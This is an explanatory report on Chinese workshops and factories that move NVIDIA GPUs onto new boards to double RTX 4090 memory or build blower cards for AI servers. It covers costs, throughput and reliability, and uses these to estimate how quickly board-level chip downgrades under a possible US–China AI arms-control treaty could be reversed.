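# Chinese GPU rework shops and the reversal of board-level downgrades to AI chips

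## How AI accelerators are built and what a board-level downgrade changes

An AI accelerator is a processor designed for the many multiplications and additions needed to train and run AI models. Many accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games, and the American company NVIDIA sells the best-known ones. In China, workshops and small factories take NVIDIA hardware apart and rebuild it. They move gaming graphics chips onto new circuit boards, increase the memory of the RTX 4090 gaming card from 24 to 48 gigabytes (GB), and repair A100 and H100 data-center accelerators. The United States restricts the export of both accelerators to China.

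If the United States and China made an arms control agreement to cut the computing power they devote to AI, each would have surplus chips. One proposal is to downgrade these chips instead of destroying them, so that they lose most of their value for advanced AI but keep some civilian use. That only helps if a state that changed its mind could not quickly restore them. Commercial workshops that remove GPUs from their boards are one of the few sources of evidence on how quickly this could be done, though the evidence is indirect.

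### From the die to the server

An accelerator does its computing on a piece of silicon called the die. The die of NVIDIA's H100 measures 814 square millimeters and has 80 billion transistors (NVIDIA, 2022). The arithmetic happens in core blocks, units of circuitry repeated across the die that NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. The full H100 design has 144 of them. The die also contains the circuits that exchange data with memory and with other chips, so it limits how fast the accelerator can do either.

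The die is sealed in a package along with the substrate under it and any other parts the manufacturer includes. In the H100, these include high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the die. A thin layer called the interposer connects the stacks to the die. Five working stacks supply the H100's 80 GB and exchange data with the die over 5,120 lines. The RTX 4090 has only 384 such lines. It uses GDDR, an ordinary type of memory that comes as separate chips soldered to the board around the GPU. Each GDDR line runs about four times as fast as an HBM line on the H100, but the RTX 4090 still moves less data per second in total. Placement matters more than speed to anyone who wants to alter the hardware, because GDDR chips are exposed on the board, while HBM can be reached only by opening the package.

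The board carries the package, the power supply, the connectors and, on gaming cards, the memory. The underside of the package has a grid of small solder balls that rest on matching metal pads on the board. When heated, the balls melt, then harden into joints that hold the package in place and carry its power and signals. Solder can be melted again, so a technician can lift the package off, give it fresh solder balls and attach it to another board, which the trade calls rework.

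Developers spread the training of a large AI model over thousands of accelerators, which have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and slow links leave the core blocks idle. NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, moves 900 GB per second in and out of each H100 in a server, about seven times as much as PCIe, the standard slot connection in ordinary computers. With external switches, NVLink can join up to 256 H100s across 32 servers. Linking GPUs this way requires working circuits in the die, wiring and connectors on the board, and switch chips and cables outside the board.

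Finally, firmware and fuses set the card's operating limits. Firmware is a low-level program stored on the card that configures the GPU at start-up, including its clock speed and maximum power. Fuses are one-time settings that the manufacturer writes into the die, for example to disable core blocks. The H100 die has 144 core blocks, but no version on sale has them all running. The server version has 132 and the plug-in card 114. Chipmakers disable blocks partly because a die this large rarely comes out flawless, and switching off the flawed blocks lets them sell the rest. It also lets them make cheaper and more expensive products from one design.

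### A gaming card and two kinds of H100

The H100 figures below come from NVIDIA's data sheet and technical description. Core blocks differ between the gaming and data-center designs, so the number of blocks can be compared only between the two H100s.

| | RTX 4090 | H100 plug-in card (PCIe) | H100 server module (SXM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core blocks in use | 128 | 114 | 132 |
| Memory | 24 GB GDDR, on the board | 80 GB HBM, in the package | 80 GB HBM, in the package |
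| Memory bandwidth | about 1 TB per second | 2 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second |
| Maximum power | 450 W | 300–350 W | 700 W |
| NVLink to other GPUs | none | 600 GB per second | 900 GB per second |
| Where it goes | slot in a desktop computer | slot in a standard server | baseboard that holds several modules |

The RTX 4090 is a complete consumer product with its own cooler and display outputs. It has no NVLink, so several cards in one machine can exchange data only through their PCIe slots. This limits them in large training runs but matters much less for running a model that fits on one card. Extra memory makes the card much more useful for AI because it allows larger models to fit.

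The H100 plug-in card has a similar shape but an entirely different interior. It fits a standard server, whose airflow cools it. At 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI work, the card is rated on the data sheet at 1,513 trillion operations per second, 24 percent less than the module's 1,979 trillion. (Both figures assume that the chip can skip certain zeros in the calculation.) The card has only 14 percent fewer core blocks, so the rest of the gap must come from slower clocks, which is consistent with a power ceiling about half as high. The difference between the two products therefore comes partly from the die and partly from the operating limits.

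The server module is a small board with the H100 package and its power circuitry on top and connectors underneath. It has no bracket or fan, and it needs a baseboard to supply power and connect it to other modules. Large AI developers want this version, but its advantage over the card depends on surrounding equipment that could also be counted, removed or destroyed under an agreement.

### What to do with surplus chips

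*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes the usual case for governments to limit AI through hardware: large training runs draw enough power for outsiders to detect them, suppliers can deny buyers the chips, and inspectors can measure computing power. No treaty on AI chips exists yet. One of the drafts, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would gather chips into monitored facilities and forbid concentrations of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, anywhere else.

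Suppose a state owns one million H100s and agrees to keep 100,000 at full capability. It can destroy the other 900,000, store them under watch, or downgrade them.

Destruction is the easiest of the three options to check. Inspectors count the chips going into the shredder, examine what comes out, and do not have to return. The initial count still has to be right, because undeclared chips escape all three options. The main drawback is waste. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 900,000 of them would have cost roughly $28 billion, and the owners would also lose the chips' remaining useful life. A government would struggle to persuade the companies that paid for the hardware to accept this loss, so it might agree to a smaller cut.

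Storing the chips avoids destroying them, but they sit idle in a warehouse behind seals and cameras and lose value every year as newer designs appear. Inspectors have to keep watching for as long as the agreement lasts. If the state expels the inspectors, it still has 900,000 intact accelerators and only needs to reinstall them. Alternatively, the chips could run in monitored facilities while inspectors check what they are running. This would recover most of the chips' value but require far more demanding monitoring.

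Downgrading is meant to preserve some of the chips' value without leaving a stockpile of fully capable chips in storage. Nuclear arms control offers a loose precedent. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons program into reactor fuel, which American power stations burned. The diluted fuel kept its civilian value, and turning it back into weapons material would have required enriching it again.

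A downgraded accelerator's remaining uses depend on what it lost. An H100 without its fast links could still run scientific simulations, or an AI model that fits in 80 GB of memory. It could not be reused for gaming, because NVIDIA built only four of its core blocks to process graphics.

A state might reverse the downgrades, since whatever keeps a downgraded chip useful also gives its owner something to restore. In the example above, restoring 100,000 chips, one in nine of those downgraded, would give the state twice the computing power the agreement allowed, and restoring them all would give it ten times the allowed amount. A downgrade therefore has to hold on nearly all the chips, against an owner with plenty of money and engineers.

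A board-level downgrade does not necessarily have to hold forever. The useful measure is reversal time, the time a state would need to return a given number of downgraded chips to full use. A year might give other governments time to notice and respond, while a week probably would not. Ansari similarly argues that hardware controls in general should ensure that tampering leaves evidence, as in international nuclear inspections, because tamper-proof hardware is too much to ask.

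### Four levels of downgrade

A downgrade can act on the board, the firmware, the package or the die.

A board-level downgrade changes the board, its connectors or its soldered parts, and leaves the package intact. The parties might take H100 packages off their server modules and solder them to simpler boards that have no NVLink wiring and a power supply too weak for full speed. On gaming cards, they could also remove some of the memory. Inspectors could see much of this by eye, which is an advantage. But the H100's core blocks and HBM would be unchanged. To get the original accelerator back, a state would need suitable boards and people who can move a package from one board to another. The Chinese shops already do this kind of work, so their experience is most relevant to this level of downgrade.

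Changing the firmware is the cheapest way to downgrade a board. An operator could load a version that lowers the clock speed or power ceiling without any soldering, and could in principle do so for thousands of cards where they stand. Anyone able to load the old version could reverse the change just as quickly, so the downgrade would be only as strong as the cryptographic checks that stop a GPU from running unapproved firmware. Existing hardware offers limited help. The H100 has built-in counters that track arithmetic operations and NVLink traffic, and analysts at RAND, an American research organization, have suggested adapting them to enforce a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this the weakest of three designs for metering computation on the chip when the owner is an adversary, because NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and they are accessible through firmware interfaces.

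A package-level downgrade would damage or remove something inside the sealed package. Each HBM stack on an H100 holds 16 GB, so disabling three of the five would leave 32 GB, provided that the GPU still ran. To reverse this, a state would have to open the package and replace memory on the interposer, which is work for a chip-packaging plant, or find new dies and start again. Desoldering the package from its board would not help. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites S&P Global Market Intelligence as saying that advanced packaging and memory supplies have struggled to keep up with AI demand, so large-scale repairs would probably compete with the production of new accelerators. The parties to the agreement would also face a problem, because it is far from clear that anyone could disable part of the memory in hundreds of thousands of finished packages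 without ruining many of them.

The obvious way to downgrade a chip at the die level is to set fuses. A manufacturer that can sell a 144-block design with 114 blocks running could presumably sell it with 40. NVIDIA went some way in this direction for commercial reasons with the H20, a chip of the same generation as the H100 that it made to fit under American export limits. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports an estimate that the H20 is one-sixth as powerful as the H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory. But the H20 was already weaker when it left the factory, whereas a treaty would have to weaken chips that customers already own. Whether anyone could set further fuses in a finished H100 depends on what NVIDIA built into it.

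A deeper change is generally harder to make and harder to undo. It can also be harder to inspect, since an inspector can easily see that a connector is missing but can't tell a disabled core block from a working one by looking. A treaty could require changes at more than one level, such as the firmware and the board, so that a state would have to defeat both.

### Export controls and the repair trade

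The Chinese trade in reworked hardware owes much to scarcity. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips such as the A100 (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025), and the H100 fell under the same rules. The department widened the rules in October 2023 to cover more chips, including the RTX 4090, a gaming card. It eased its policy in January 2026, when it began to consider exports of the H200 and similar chips case by case. According to Tang and Tran, shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and the chips must pass through the United States, where they incur a 25 percent tariff. China's government then held back imports to protect its own chip industry. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved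 AI chips to China* (2026), and NVIDIA said that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H100's generation to China, without explaining why. On November 19 a new American rule extended licensing to chips for overseas data centers that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and to most advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Nanos, Patel and Sherman estimate in *No Red Flags* (2026) that the NVIDIA chips that have reached China despite the controls amount to more than 1.5 gigawatts.

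Expensive hardware that is hard to replace is worth repairing. GamersNexus reporters traveled through Asia for *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) and found independent repair shops that salvage valuable silicon from the dead boards of banned GPUs. These shops have to remove a chip package from one board without destroying it and make it work on another. A state that wanted to reverse a board-level downgrade would have to do the same.

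No chips have been downgraded under a treaty, so the shops have worked only with cards that NVIDIA built to work or that broke by accident. Nobody prepared those cards to resist restoration. The parties to a treaty could destroy the old boards, restrict the supply of new ones and damage the solder pads under the package, so a shop's success with an ordinary card may make reversal look easier than it would be. The shops' experience can also make reversal look harder than it would be for a government. A small business has to make a profit on each card and buys its parts on the open market, while a government could accept heavy losses, order boards by the hundred thousand and put a national electronics industry to work on the problem.

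## Doubling the memory of an RTX 4090

Converting the RTX 4090 from 24 to 48 GB is the best-documented job that Chinese workshops do. Technicians have performed it on camera, reviewers have taken finished cards apart, and the prices of the parts are public. The conversion upgrades the card NVIDIA sold rather than reversing a downgrade, but the main step in both jobs is moving the GPU package to a different board.

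### Why 24 GB, and how 48

The RTX 4090's die connects to its memory through 384 data lines, grouped into twelve channels of 32. On a standard card, each channel connects to one 2 GB chip, for a total of 24 GB.

The simplest way to add memory would be to replace these chips with larger ones. Harper's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB* describes how a Russian technician known as VIK-on did this with an older gaming card, the RTX 3070. He replaced its 1 GB chips with 2 GB chips, which gave the card 16 GB of VRAM (graphics memory) on its original board. This is not an option for the RTX 4090 because larger chips of its memory type, GDDR6X, are not readily available, according to Hardware Corner's *First Teardown*.

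The alternative is a clamshell layout, which puts two chips on each channel, one on each side of the board. Each chip uses 16 of the channel's 32 lines. With 24 chips of 2 GB, the card has 48 GB. NVIDIA also uses this layout. The RTX 3090, an older gaming card, has 24 chips of 1 GB, and the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card with the same die design as the RTX 4090, has 24 chips of 2 GB.

Capacity doubles, but bandwidth does not. Each line carries 21 gigabits per second and a byte has eight bits, so the total for both versions of the card is

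384 lines × 21 gigabits per second ÷ 8 = 1,008 GB per second.

Each memory chip on a converted card supplies 42 GB per second, compared with 84 GB per second on a standard card, because it has half as many data lines. The converted card has twice as many chips, so its total memory bandwidth is unchanged.

The same arithmetic helps in judging sellers' claims. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* also mentions a 96 GB version of the RTX 4090D, a slightly slower model that NVIDIA made for China. That claim is doubtful because a card with 24 positions would need 4 GB chips of GDDR6X. A 96 GB version of the newer RTX 5090 is at least possible, because that GPU has sixteen channels and uses a later type of memory that comes in 3 GB chips. Two chips on each channel make 96 GB.

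### What the extra memory allows

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers set during training, and a GPU runs it fastest when all of them fit in the card's memory. At 16-bit precision, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB, far too much for either version of the RTX 4090. Users therefore often compress models to about 4 bits per parameter, which somewhat reduces their quality. In one common 4-bit format, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 19.1 GB and one with 70 billion takes up 38.9 GB, according to Hardware Corner. A standard card can hold only the smaller model, while a converted card can hold the larger one with about 9 GB left for the data that builds up during a conversation.

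Bandwidth then determines how fast the model can generate text. It produces one token, or word fragment, at a time, and for each token the GPU must read nearly all the parameters from memory. At 1,008 GB per second, the GPU can read 38.9 GB about 26 times a second, so a single user would get at most 26 tokens per second.

With a standard card, about 15 GB of the same model would have to stay in the computer's main memory. The card's PCIe slot carries about 32 GB per second in each direction, so fetching that part would take almost half a second for every token, and the limit would fall to about two tokens per second. Software can avoid some of this delay by having the computer's main processor do part of the work, but the model would still run much more slowly than one that fits on the card.

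An owner can also get 48 GB by splitting a model between two 24 GB cards, which takes more space and power. Two of NVIDIA's old Tesla P40 data-center cards also add up to 48 GB and cost very little, but Hardware Corner gives their bandwidth as only 340 GB per second. The L40 and A40, newer data-center cards, have 48 GB each, but they are expensive and have no fans, so they need a server's airflow or improvised cooling.

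The conversion does much less for training, because the core blocks and the slow PCIe connection to other cards stay the same.

### The VIK-on demonstration

VIK-on later converted an RTX 4090 on video, and Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, used the video to explain how Chinese factories do it. The work starts with a kit, sold for about $142 in China, that includes a board with memory positions on both sides and most of the small components already in place. The kit also includes a blower, a cooler whose single fan pushes air along the card and out the end. Blowers are loud, but they let several cards sit close together in a server.

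VIK-on moved only the GPU package and the twelve memory chips from an MSI-brand RTX 4090 to the new board, then added twelve more memory chips from defective cards. Whoever designed and built the board had therefore already done much of the work, leaving the technician 25 parts to attach, which takes good equipment and practice. Harper calls the job high-risk and advises readers against it.

The card also needs firmware configured for 48 GB. Tom's Hardware reports that VIK-on loaded a leaked, modified version, but Harper reports that the board arrived with suitable firmware installed. If suppliers do ship boards this way, a shop can convert cards without knowing anything about firmware. Harper adds that leaked files also made the custom boards possible, so the trade depends partly on information that NVIDIA meant to keep private.

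Repairers first used such firmware to reduce memory. Around the time of the RTX 20 series, which came out in 2018, enthusiasts learned to switch off individual memory channels, and repair shops used this to salvage cards with a broken channel. This put odd products on the market, such as RTX 3090s with 20 GB instead of 24. Modders then found that they could also increase the capacity if the board had room for the chips.

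Firmware can make a card report memory it doesn't have. Tom's Hardware's *Modders use jumper wires and a custom BIOS* describes technicians who loaded firmware for double-sided boards onto an RTX 4090, after which the card reported 48 GB. A buyer or arms inspector would have to test the memory or look at the board to be sure of the card's real capacity.

### Two hours in a repair shop

GamersNexus filmed an entire conversion at a repair shop in Zhengzhou, China, for its August 2025 film, which it republished as text in December. The shop mainly repairs graphics cards for consumers and companies. Customers find it through the owner's well-known repair videos on Bilibili, a Chinese video site.

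The donor was an RTX 4090 that had been repaired six times. It worked, but its board was in such poor condition that another failure seemed likely, so the GPU and memory were worth moving to a new board. The staff tested the card, took it apart, and removed the GPU and memory chips. They cleaned the parts, gave them new solder balls, and attached them to the new board along with twelve more memory chips bought online. They then held a heat sink against the GPU and switched the card on. When it produced a picture, they fitted a blower and tested it again.

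The new board came from an outside supplier, which had already placed the power components by machine. The owner said many shops sell such boards.

GamersNexus put the elapsed time for converting one card at "within 2 hours, start to finish", with all the parts at hand and a film crew asking questions. At this pace, a technician working on one card at a time could finish four in an eight-hour day, and perhaps more by starting on the next card while a board heats or cools. The shop tests about 50 cards a day, but that number appears to include ordinary repairs, so it is a poor guide to how many conversions the shop could do. Some customers order 10 or 20 converted cards at a time for AI work.

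The staff told GamersNexus that 99 percent of conversions succeed. But after the card started, someone in the room said they had been lucky, because a card does not always start on the first attempt. The 99 percent probably includes cards that needed a second attempt, which would take longer than two hours.

The owner did not consider moving a GPU especially difficult. The shop routinely replaces GPU packages, which the owner described as easier than other repairs under way that day. A repairer has to find the fault in a dead card, often without an official circuit diagram, while a conversion follows the same steps each time and starts with parts that usually work.

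Such shops are rare in the United States. Steve Burke, the editor of GamersNexus, says in ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China* that he knows of no American shop that modifies memory. The film attributes this largely to labor costs.

### What a conversion costs

GDDR6X chips cost $24 each on Chinese shopping sites when Tom's Hardware priced a conversion. Twelve cost $288, and the $142 kit brought the total to $430. With a donor card at its original American price of $1,599, the parts for a 48 GB card cost $2,029. Converted cards sold for around $3,320 in China, which left $1,291, or 39 percent of the price, for labor, equipment, shipping, failures and profit.

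The donor card is most of the cost, and $1,599 was a low estimate for it. GamersNexus also reported on a smuggler who drives around the western United States buying RTX 4090s for $2,000 each because Chinese shops can convert them. The smuggler makes a little under $300 per card before travel costs, so the smuggler's buyers must pay about $2,300. At that price, the parts for a conversion would cost about $2,730. The Zhengzhou shop quoted a little over 20,000 yuan, or about $2,800, for a finished card, which would leave almost nothing for labor. The shop can charge that price because its customers generally bring their own cards and pay for the service.

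Memory and graphics cards have become much more expensive since then, mainly because AI data centers are buying so much memory. The market research firm TrendForce predicted that contract prices for conventional memory chips would rise by 90 to 95 percent in the first quarter of 2026, EMSNow reported. According to EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*, TrendForce expected the price of graphics memory to rise further in the second quarter because manufacturers were devoting little capacity to it. In July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast a further price increase of 13 to 18 percent for conventional memory.

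None of these figures is a price for GDDR6X. A closer guide is the $282 that a Japanese shop charged in August 2026 to add 11 GB to an RTX 2080 Ti, an older gaming card. That is about $25 per GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese repair shop sells GDDR6 VRAM upgrades for $25 per GB*. It is roughly twice the $12 per GB in the earlier estimate for the RTX 4090, though the comparison is imperfect because the Japanese price includes labor and GDDR6 is a slightly older type of memory.

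The price of donor cards has risen too. In May 2026, TweakTown's price listing showed a new RTX 4090 at $3,840 in the United States, and in August *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Bendle, 2026) found that prices of current graphics cards were still rising. The table compares the published estimate with two others, one using the smuggler's prices and one using the 2026 prices above. The table assumes the kit still costs $142.

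| | Published estimate | Smuggled donor card, 2025 | New donor card at US price, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor card | $1,599 | about $2,300 | $3,840 |
| Board and cooler | $142 | $142 | $142 |
| Additional 24 GB of memory | $288 | $288 | about $600 |
| Total | $2,029 | about $2,730 | about $4,580 |

The figures in the last column are probably too high for a Chinese workshop, which would look for used or damaged cards instead of paying American retail prices. In September 2026, a Shenzhen manufacturer listed RTX 5090s with 96 GB on Alibaba for $3,888, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*. An unmodified RTX 5090 with 32 GB cost $5,090 in the United States at about that time, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). If the listing is genuine, the manufacturer must get its GPUs for far less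 than American shoppers pay.

Higher costs do not necessarily end the trade, because the price of converted cards has presumably risen too and has always varied. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* gave a range of 20,000 to 40,000 yuan, or about $2,700 to $5,500, for 48 GB cards in 2025.

NVIDIA charges enough for its high-memory cards that the shops can undercut it by a wide margin. A converted RTX 4090D cost about $2,500 in China when the RTX 6000 Ada, with the same amount of memory, cost $7,000, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI, cloud firms add VRAM to RTX 40 series GPUs*. The price gap is wider in the next generation. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999. The RTX PRO 5500, which has the same GPU configuration and 52 GB more memory, was listed at $17,999 in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202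 configuration*.

### Tests and failures

The Russian YouTube channel My Computer took apart and tested a finished 48 GB card. Its board had 24 memory positions and closely resembled the RTX 3090's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration*. The reviewer thought it was well designed, with solid power circuitry and proper cooling for the memory on the back. Hardware Corner, which covered the same review, adds that the memory chips looked new and had matching dates, while the GPU may have come from a used card.

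Windows recognized the card, and it ran with NVIDIA's ordinary drivers. In a demanding half-hour graphics test, it held a clock speed of about 2.7 gigahertz, which is normal for an RTX 4090, without overheating. It was extremely loud, at 65 decibels. The extra memory helped little in games, because most do not need more than 24 GB.

These results show that a converted card can work as well as a standard one, but not that most do. The reviewer got the card from a store that was selling the model for about $4,400 and had a strong incentive to supply a good one. Half an hour of testing is also too short to reveal weak solder joints, which may crack only after months of heating and cooling.

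The owner of a dead 48 GB RTX 4090 tried to revive it by forcing a large current through it, then sent it to Northwest Repair, an experienced repair business. Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 4090 gets cooked beyond salvation* reports that replacing memory and patching several connections did not help, because wiring buried inside the custom board had failed. It is unclear whether the board was poor to begin with or the owner ruined it.

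Nobody appears to have published an independent failure rate. Buyers get no warranty from NVIDIA, and Hardware Corner warns that the quality of the work may vary between shops.

A GPU can survive the failure of its board. Burke says that the silicon on a graphics card rarely dies and that the fault is usually in a small component costing a few cents. A shop could therefore move the GPU from a failed conversion to another board. Each move could damage the GPU, though, and no one has reported how many moves it can survive.

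### A limit set by the board

The shops double the RTX 4090's memory by replacing its board and firmware, not by unlocking anything in the die. The die could already address 48 GB, as the RTX 6000 Ada shows. The standard card stopped at 24 GB because its board had only twelve memory positions and its firmware matched the board.

More skillful soldering could not remove the limits within the die. A converted card still has 128 working streaming multiprocessors, while the RTX 6000 Ada has 142. Its memory bandwidth is unchanged, and it still has no NVLink.

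If a treaty limited gaming cards by removing half their memory, or by moving their GPUs to boards with fewer memory positions, a competent repair shop could probably restore each card in a few hours. The shop would need boards, memory chips and suitable firmware, and the Chinese shops had unusually easy access to all three. NVIDIA had already shown that the layout worked, leaked files helped with the boards and firmware, and memory chips were sold openly. A state without these advantages would have to do the engineering first, though only once for each type of card.

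The method cannot add memory to an A100 or H100, because their HBM is inside the package.

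## Factory conversion of gaming cards for AI servers

The repair shop in Zhengzhou rebuilds one card at a time, often to add memory. Factories elsewhere in China take gaming cards apart by the hundred. The factories that reporters have described want thinner cards, and mostly leave the memory at its original size.

A high-end gaming card usually has a cooler with three fans and takes up three or four slots in a computer. Much of its hot air stays inside the case, which is a problem mainly when several cards are packed side by side. A blower pushes the hot air out of the case and needs only two slots, so a server with room for four of the thickest gaming cards can hold eight converted ones. Eight RTX 5090s have 256 GB of memory in total.

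### The first production lines

In November 2023, a user of the Chinese forum Tieba described a visit to a factory converting RTX 4090s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*, workers removed the GPU and memory from each card, soldered them to a "special reference" board and fitted a blower. AleksandarK's *Special Chinese Factories are Dismantling NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Graphics Cards* adds that the boards were made in China and that factories tested the finished cards with demanding graphics programs and AI software.

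Moving every GPU to the same board probably appealed to the factories because it gave them one product to assemble and test, whatever the brand of the original card. The photographs showed pallets of Gainward and Palit cards, and later pictures showed cards from Asus, Colorful, Zotac and Gigabyte. Replacing only the cooler would have been simpler, but these brands often design their own boards, so a cooler that fits one card may not fit another.

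The factory had reportedly received its cards before the export ban took effect, and AleksandarK reports that NVIDIA had moved a large stock to China in anticipation. The first production lines were changing the shape of cards already in the country, so the Tom's Hardware headline, which describes this as sidestepping the ban, is misleading.

The most useful production figures come from a Financial Times report of January 2024. A factory manager told the newspaper that workers had taken apart more than 4,000 NVIDIA gaming cards in December 2023, up from about 1,000 in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. TrendForce's summary of the report, *Chinese Companies Reportedly Disassembling NVIDIA Gaming Cards for AI Development* (2024), gives the total for all factories and workshops as thousands of cards a month.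 The newspaper's sources were two factory managers and two chip buyers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*. This is a small number of sources, but they knew the trade firsthand, and later estimates are based on less evidence.

The manager was counting cards that went into the factory. AleksandarK notes that nobody outside the factories knew how many came out working. Over 26 working days, 4,000 cards come to about 154 a day. At the Zhengzhou shop's pace of four cards per technician per day, about 40 technicians could convert that many by hand, so a factory could have reached the December figure just by hiring more repairers.

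The buyers were mainly listed companies and small AI labs that had not stockpiled data-center chips before the rules tightened. AI Business, citing the Financial Times, reports that gaming chips are slow to exchange data and less capable than data-center chips of the high-precision calculations used for large language models.

Factory managers were also testing the RTX 4090D, the slower version for China. One of them found a "significant" difference in performance and thought the card might not be suitable for training language models, according to TrendForce. The card still sold, and by April 2025 Chinese data centers were reselling 48 GB versions because they had built too much capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that such a center needs to use 70 to 75 percent of its capacity to make a profit, while actual use was below 20 percent. Some owners were selling hardware to repay the loans they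 had used to buy it. It was unclear whether the resold cards had ever been used, so sales of converted cards are a poor measure of how much computing China gained from them.

### A line in Shenzhen

The most detailed account of a production line is a July 2025 video by Bilibili creator Ajian Talk about CT, a Shenzhen company that was turning RTX 5090s into blower cards. 3DTested's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes the process.

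Workers first test each card and reject any with a defective GPU or memory. They remove the cooler, use rework stations to heat the soldered GPU and memory and lift them off, and prepare these parts for a new board much as the Zhengzhou shop does. Placement machines position the parts on the new board to within 0.015 millimeters. The board then goes through an oven filled with nitrogen, which keeps the hot metal from oxidizing while the solder melts. Workers fit the blower, a metal backplate and a server bracket. Finally, they run the card for 24 hours and switch it on and off repeatedly to expose weak joints.

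The first half of this process is closer to repair work than to ordinary electronics assembly, because workers have to take apart cards with different coolers and boards and remove the chips without damaging them. The second half is ordinary assembly. To increase output, a factory would probably have to add workers and rework stations for the first half, while one oven could serve many stations.

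The 24-hour test is much more thorough than the half-hour test reviewers gave the converted RTX 4090. To run it, a factory that finishes 100 cards a day needs 100 test positions and up to 60 kilowatts of power, because each card can draw up to 600 watts.

The host's claim that CT uses only the best-performing GPUs and discards the weak ones sounds like advertising, since a company that has paid thousands of dollars for a card has little reason to throw away a working GPU. The video also does not establish how many cards CT has converted. It shows stacks of retail boxes, from which Wccftech, a hardware news site, concludes that the company has "probably" converted thousands. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* gives the same figure. Both articles describe a Bilibili video of the same kind of line, so they add little independent support.

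### The October 2026 footage

On October 23, 2026, the Hong Kong hardware site HKEPC posted footage of RTX 5090s in a Chinese conversion factory. HKEPC apparently did not film it, since its post refers to several leaked videos on X.

Nguyễn's *Hàng trăm card RTX 5090 bị tháo lấy chip để phục vụ* (2026) describes hundreds of cards in the workshop, some of them almost new. Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026) identifies cards from ASUS, Gigabyte and PNY, along with NVIDIA's own Founders Edition. They include the ROG Astral, one of the most expensive versions of the RTX 5090. The factory doesn't keep the cooler or the board, which are much of what makes that card special to gamers.

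Kicevski (2026), in *RTX 5090 Cards Are Being Rebuilt for AI Server Racks*, distinguishes the footage from HKEPC's description of it. The footage shows workers removing coolers and separating the GPUs and memory from their boards. HKEPC's description adds that workers move the chips to a different board, fit a two-slot blower with a copper base, test the card and repack it for delivery. This account is plausible because it closely matches the Shenzhen line. But Kicevski points out that the footage does not show how many cards the factory handles or how much such factories contribute to the shortage of RTX 5090s.

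Tom's Hardware went further and estimated that thousands of cards are converted every day. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026), a summary of the article, notes that the estimate rests on leaked footage. Footage of a full room is weak support for a daily rate, which also depends on how long the cards stay there:

cards finished per day = cards in the factory ÷ days each card spends there.

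A factory that holds 500 cards for two days each finishes 250 a day. If most of the 500 are sitting in boxes and the average stay is a week, it finishes about 70 a day. A 24-hour test like CT's would keep every card there for more than a day, so a workshop using it and holding hundreds of cards could finish hundreds a day at most.

Several factories together could convert thousands of cards a day, but this would be a very large business. At 2,000 a day, they would convert about 60,000 cards a month, 15 times the number the manager reported for one factory in December 2023. If each card were tested for 24 hours, 2,000 would be running at any time and could draw 1.2 megawatts. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) gives the lowest American price in September as more than $5,000. At that price, the donor cards would cost over $10 million a day. None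 of this is impossible for China's AI industry, but the Tom's Hardware estimate needs better support than a video of one workshop. The 2023 figure remains a safer guide to what a single factory can do.

### What comes from China and what comes from abroad

Chinese companies can supply nearly everything a conversion line needs except the chips. They make the boards, though leaked NVIDIA files helped with the designs. Rework stations, placement machines and ovens, whether Chinese-made or imported, are standard equipment in Chinese electronics plants. The technicians, testers and most of the known buyers are also in China.

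The legal risk seems small. Industry sources warned in 2024 that modifying the cards would violate NVIDIA's intellectual property rights, according to TrendForce, but 3DTested had seen no sign by mid-2025 that NVIDIA was pursuing the converters.

The GPUs are NVIDIA designs made in Taiwan, and the memory is also foreign. The RTX 4090 uses chips from the American company Micron, and an RTX 5090 board that leaked before the card's launch had chips from Samsung of South Korea, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen GeForce RTX 5090 PCB leaked again*. A factory that only changes the card's shape does not have to buy either part separately, because both come on the donor card. It needs extra memory and matching firmware only to increase the card's memory capacity.

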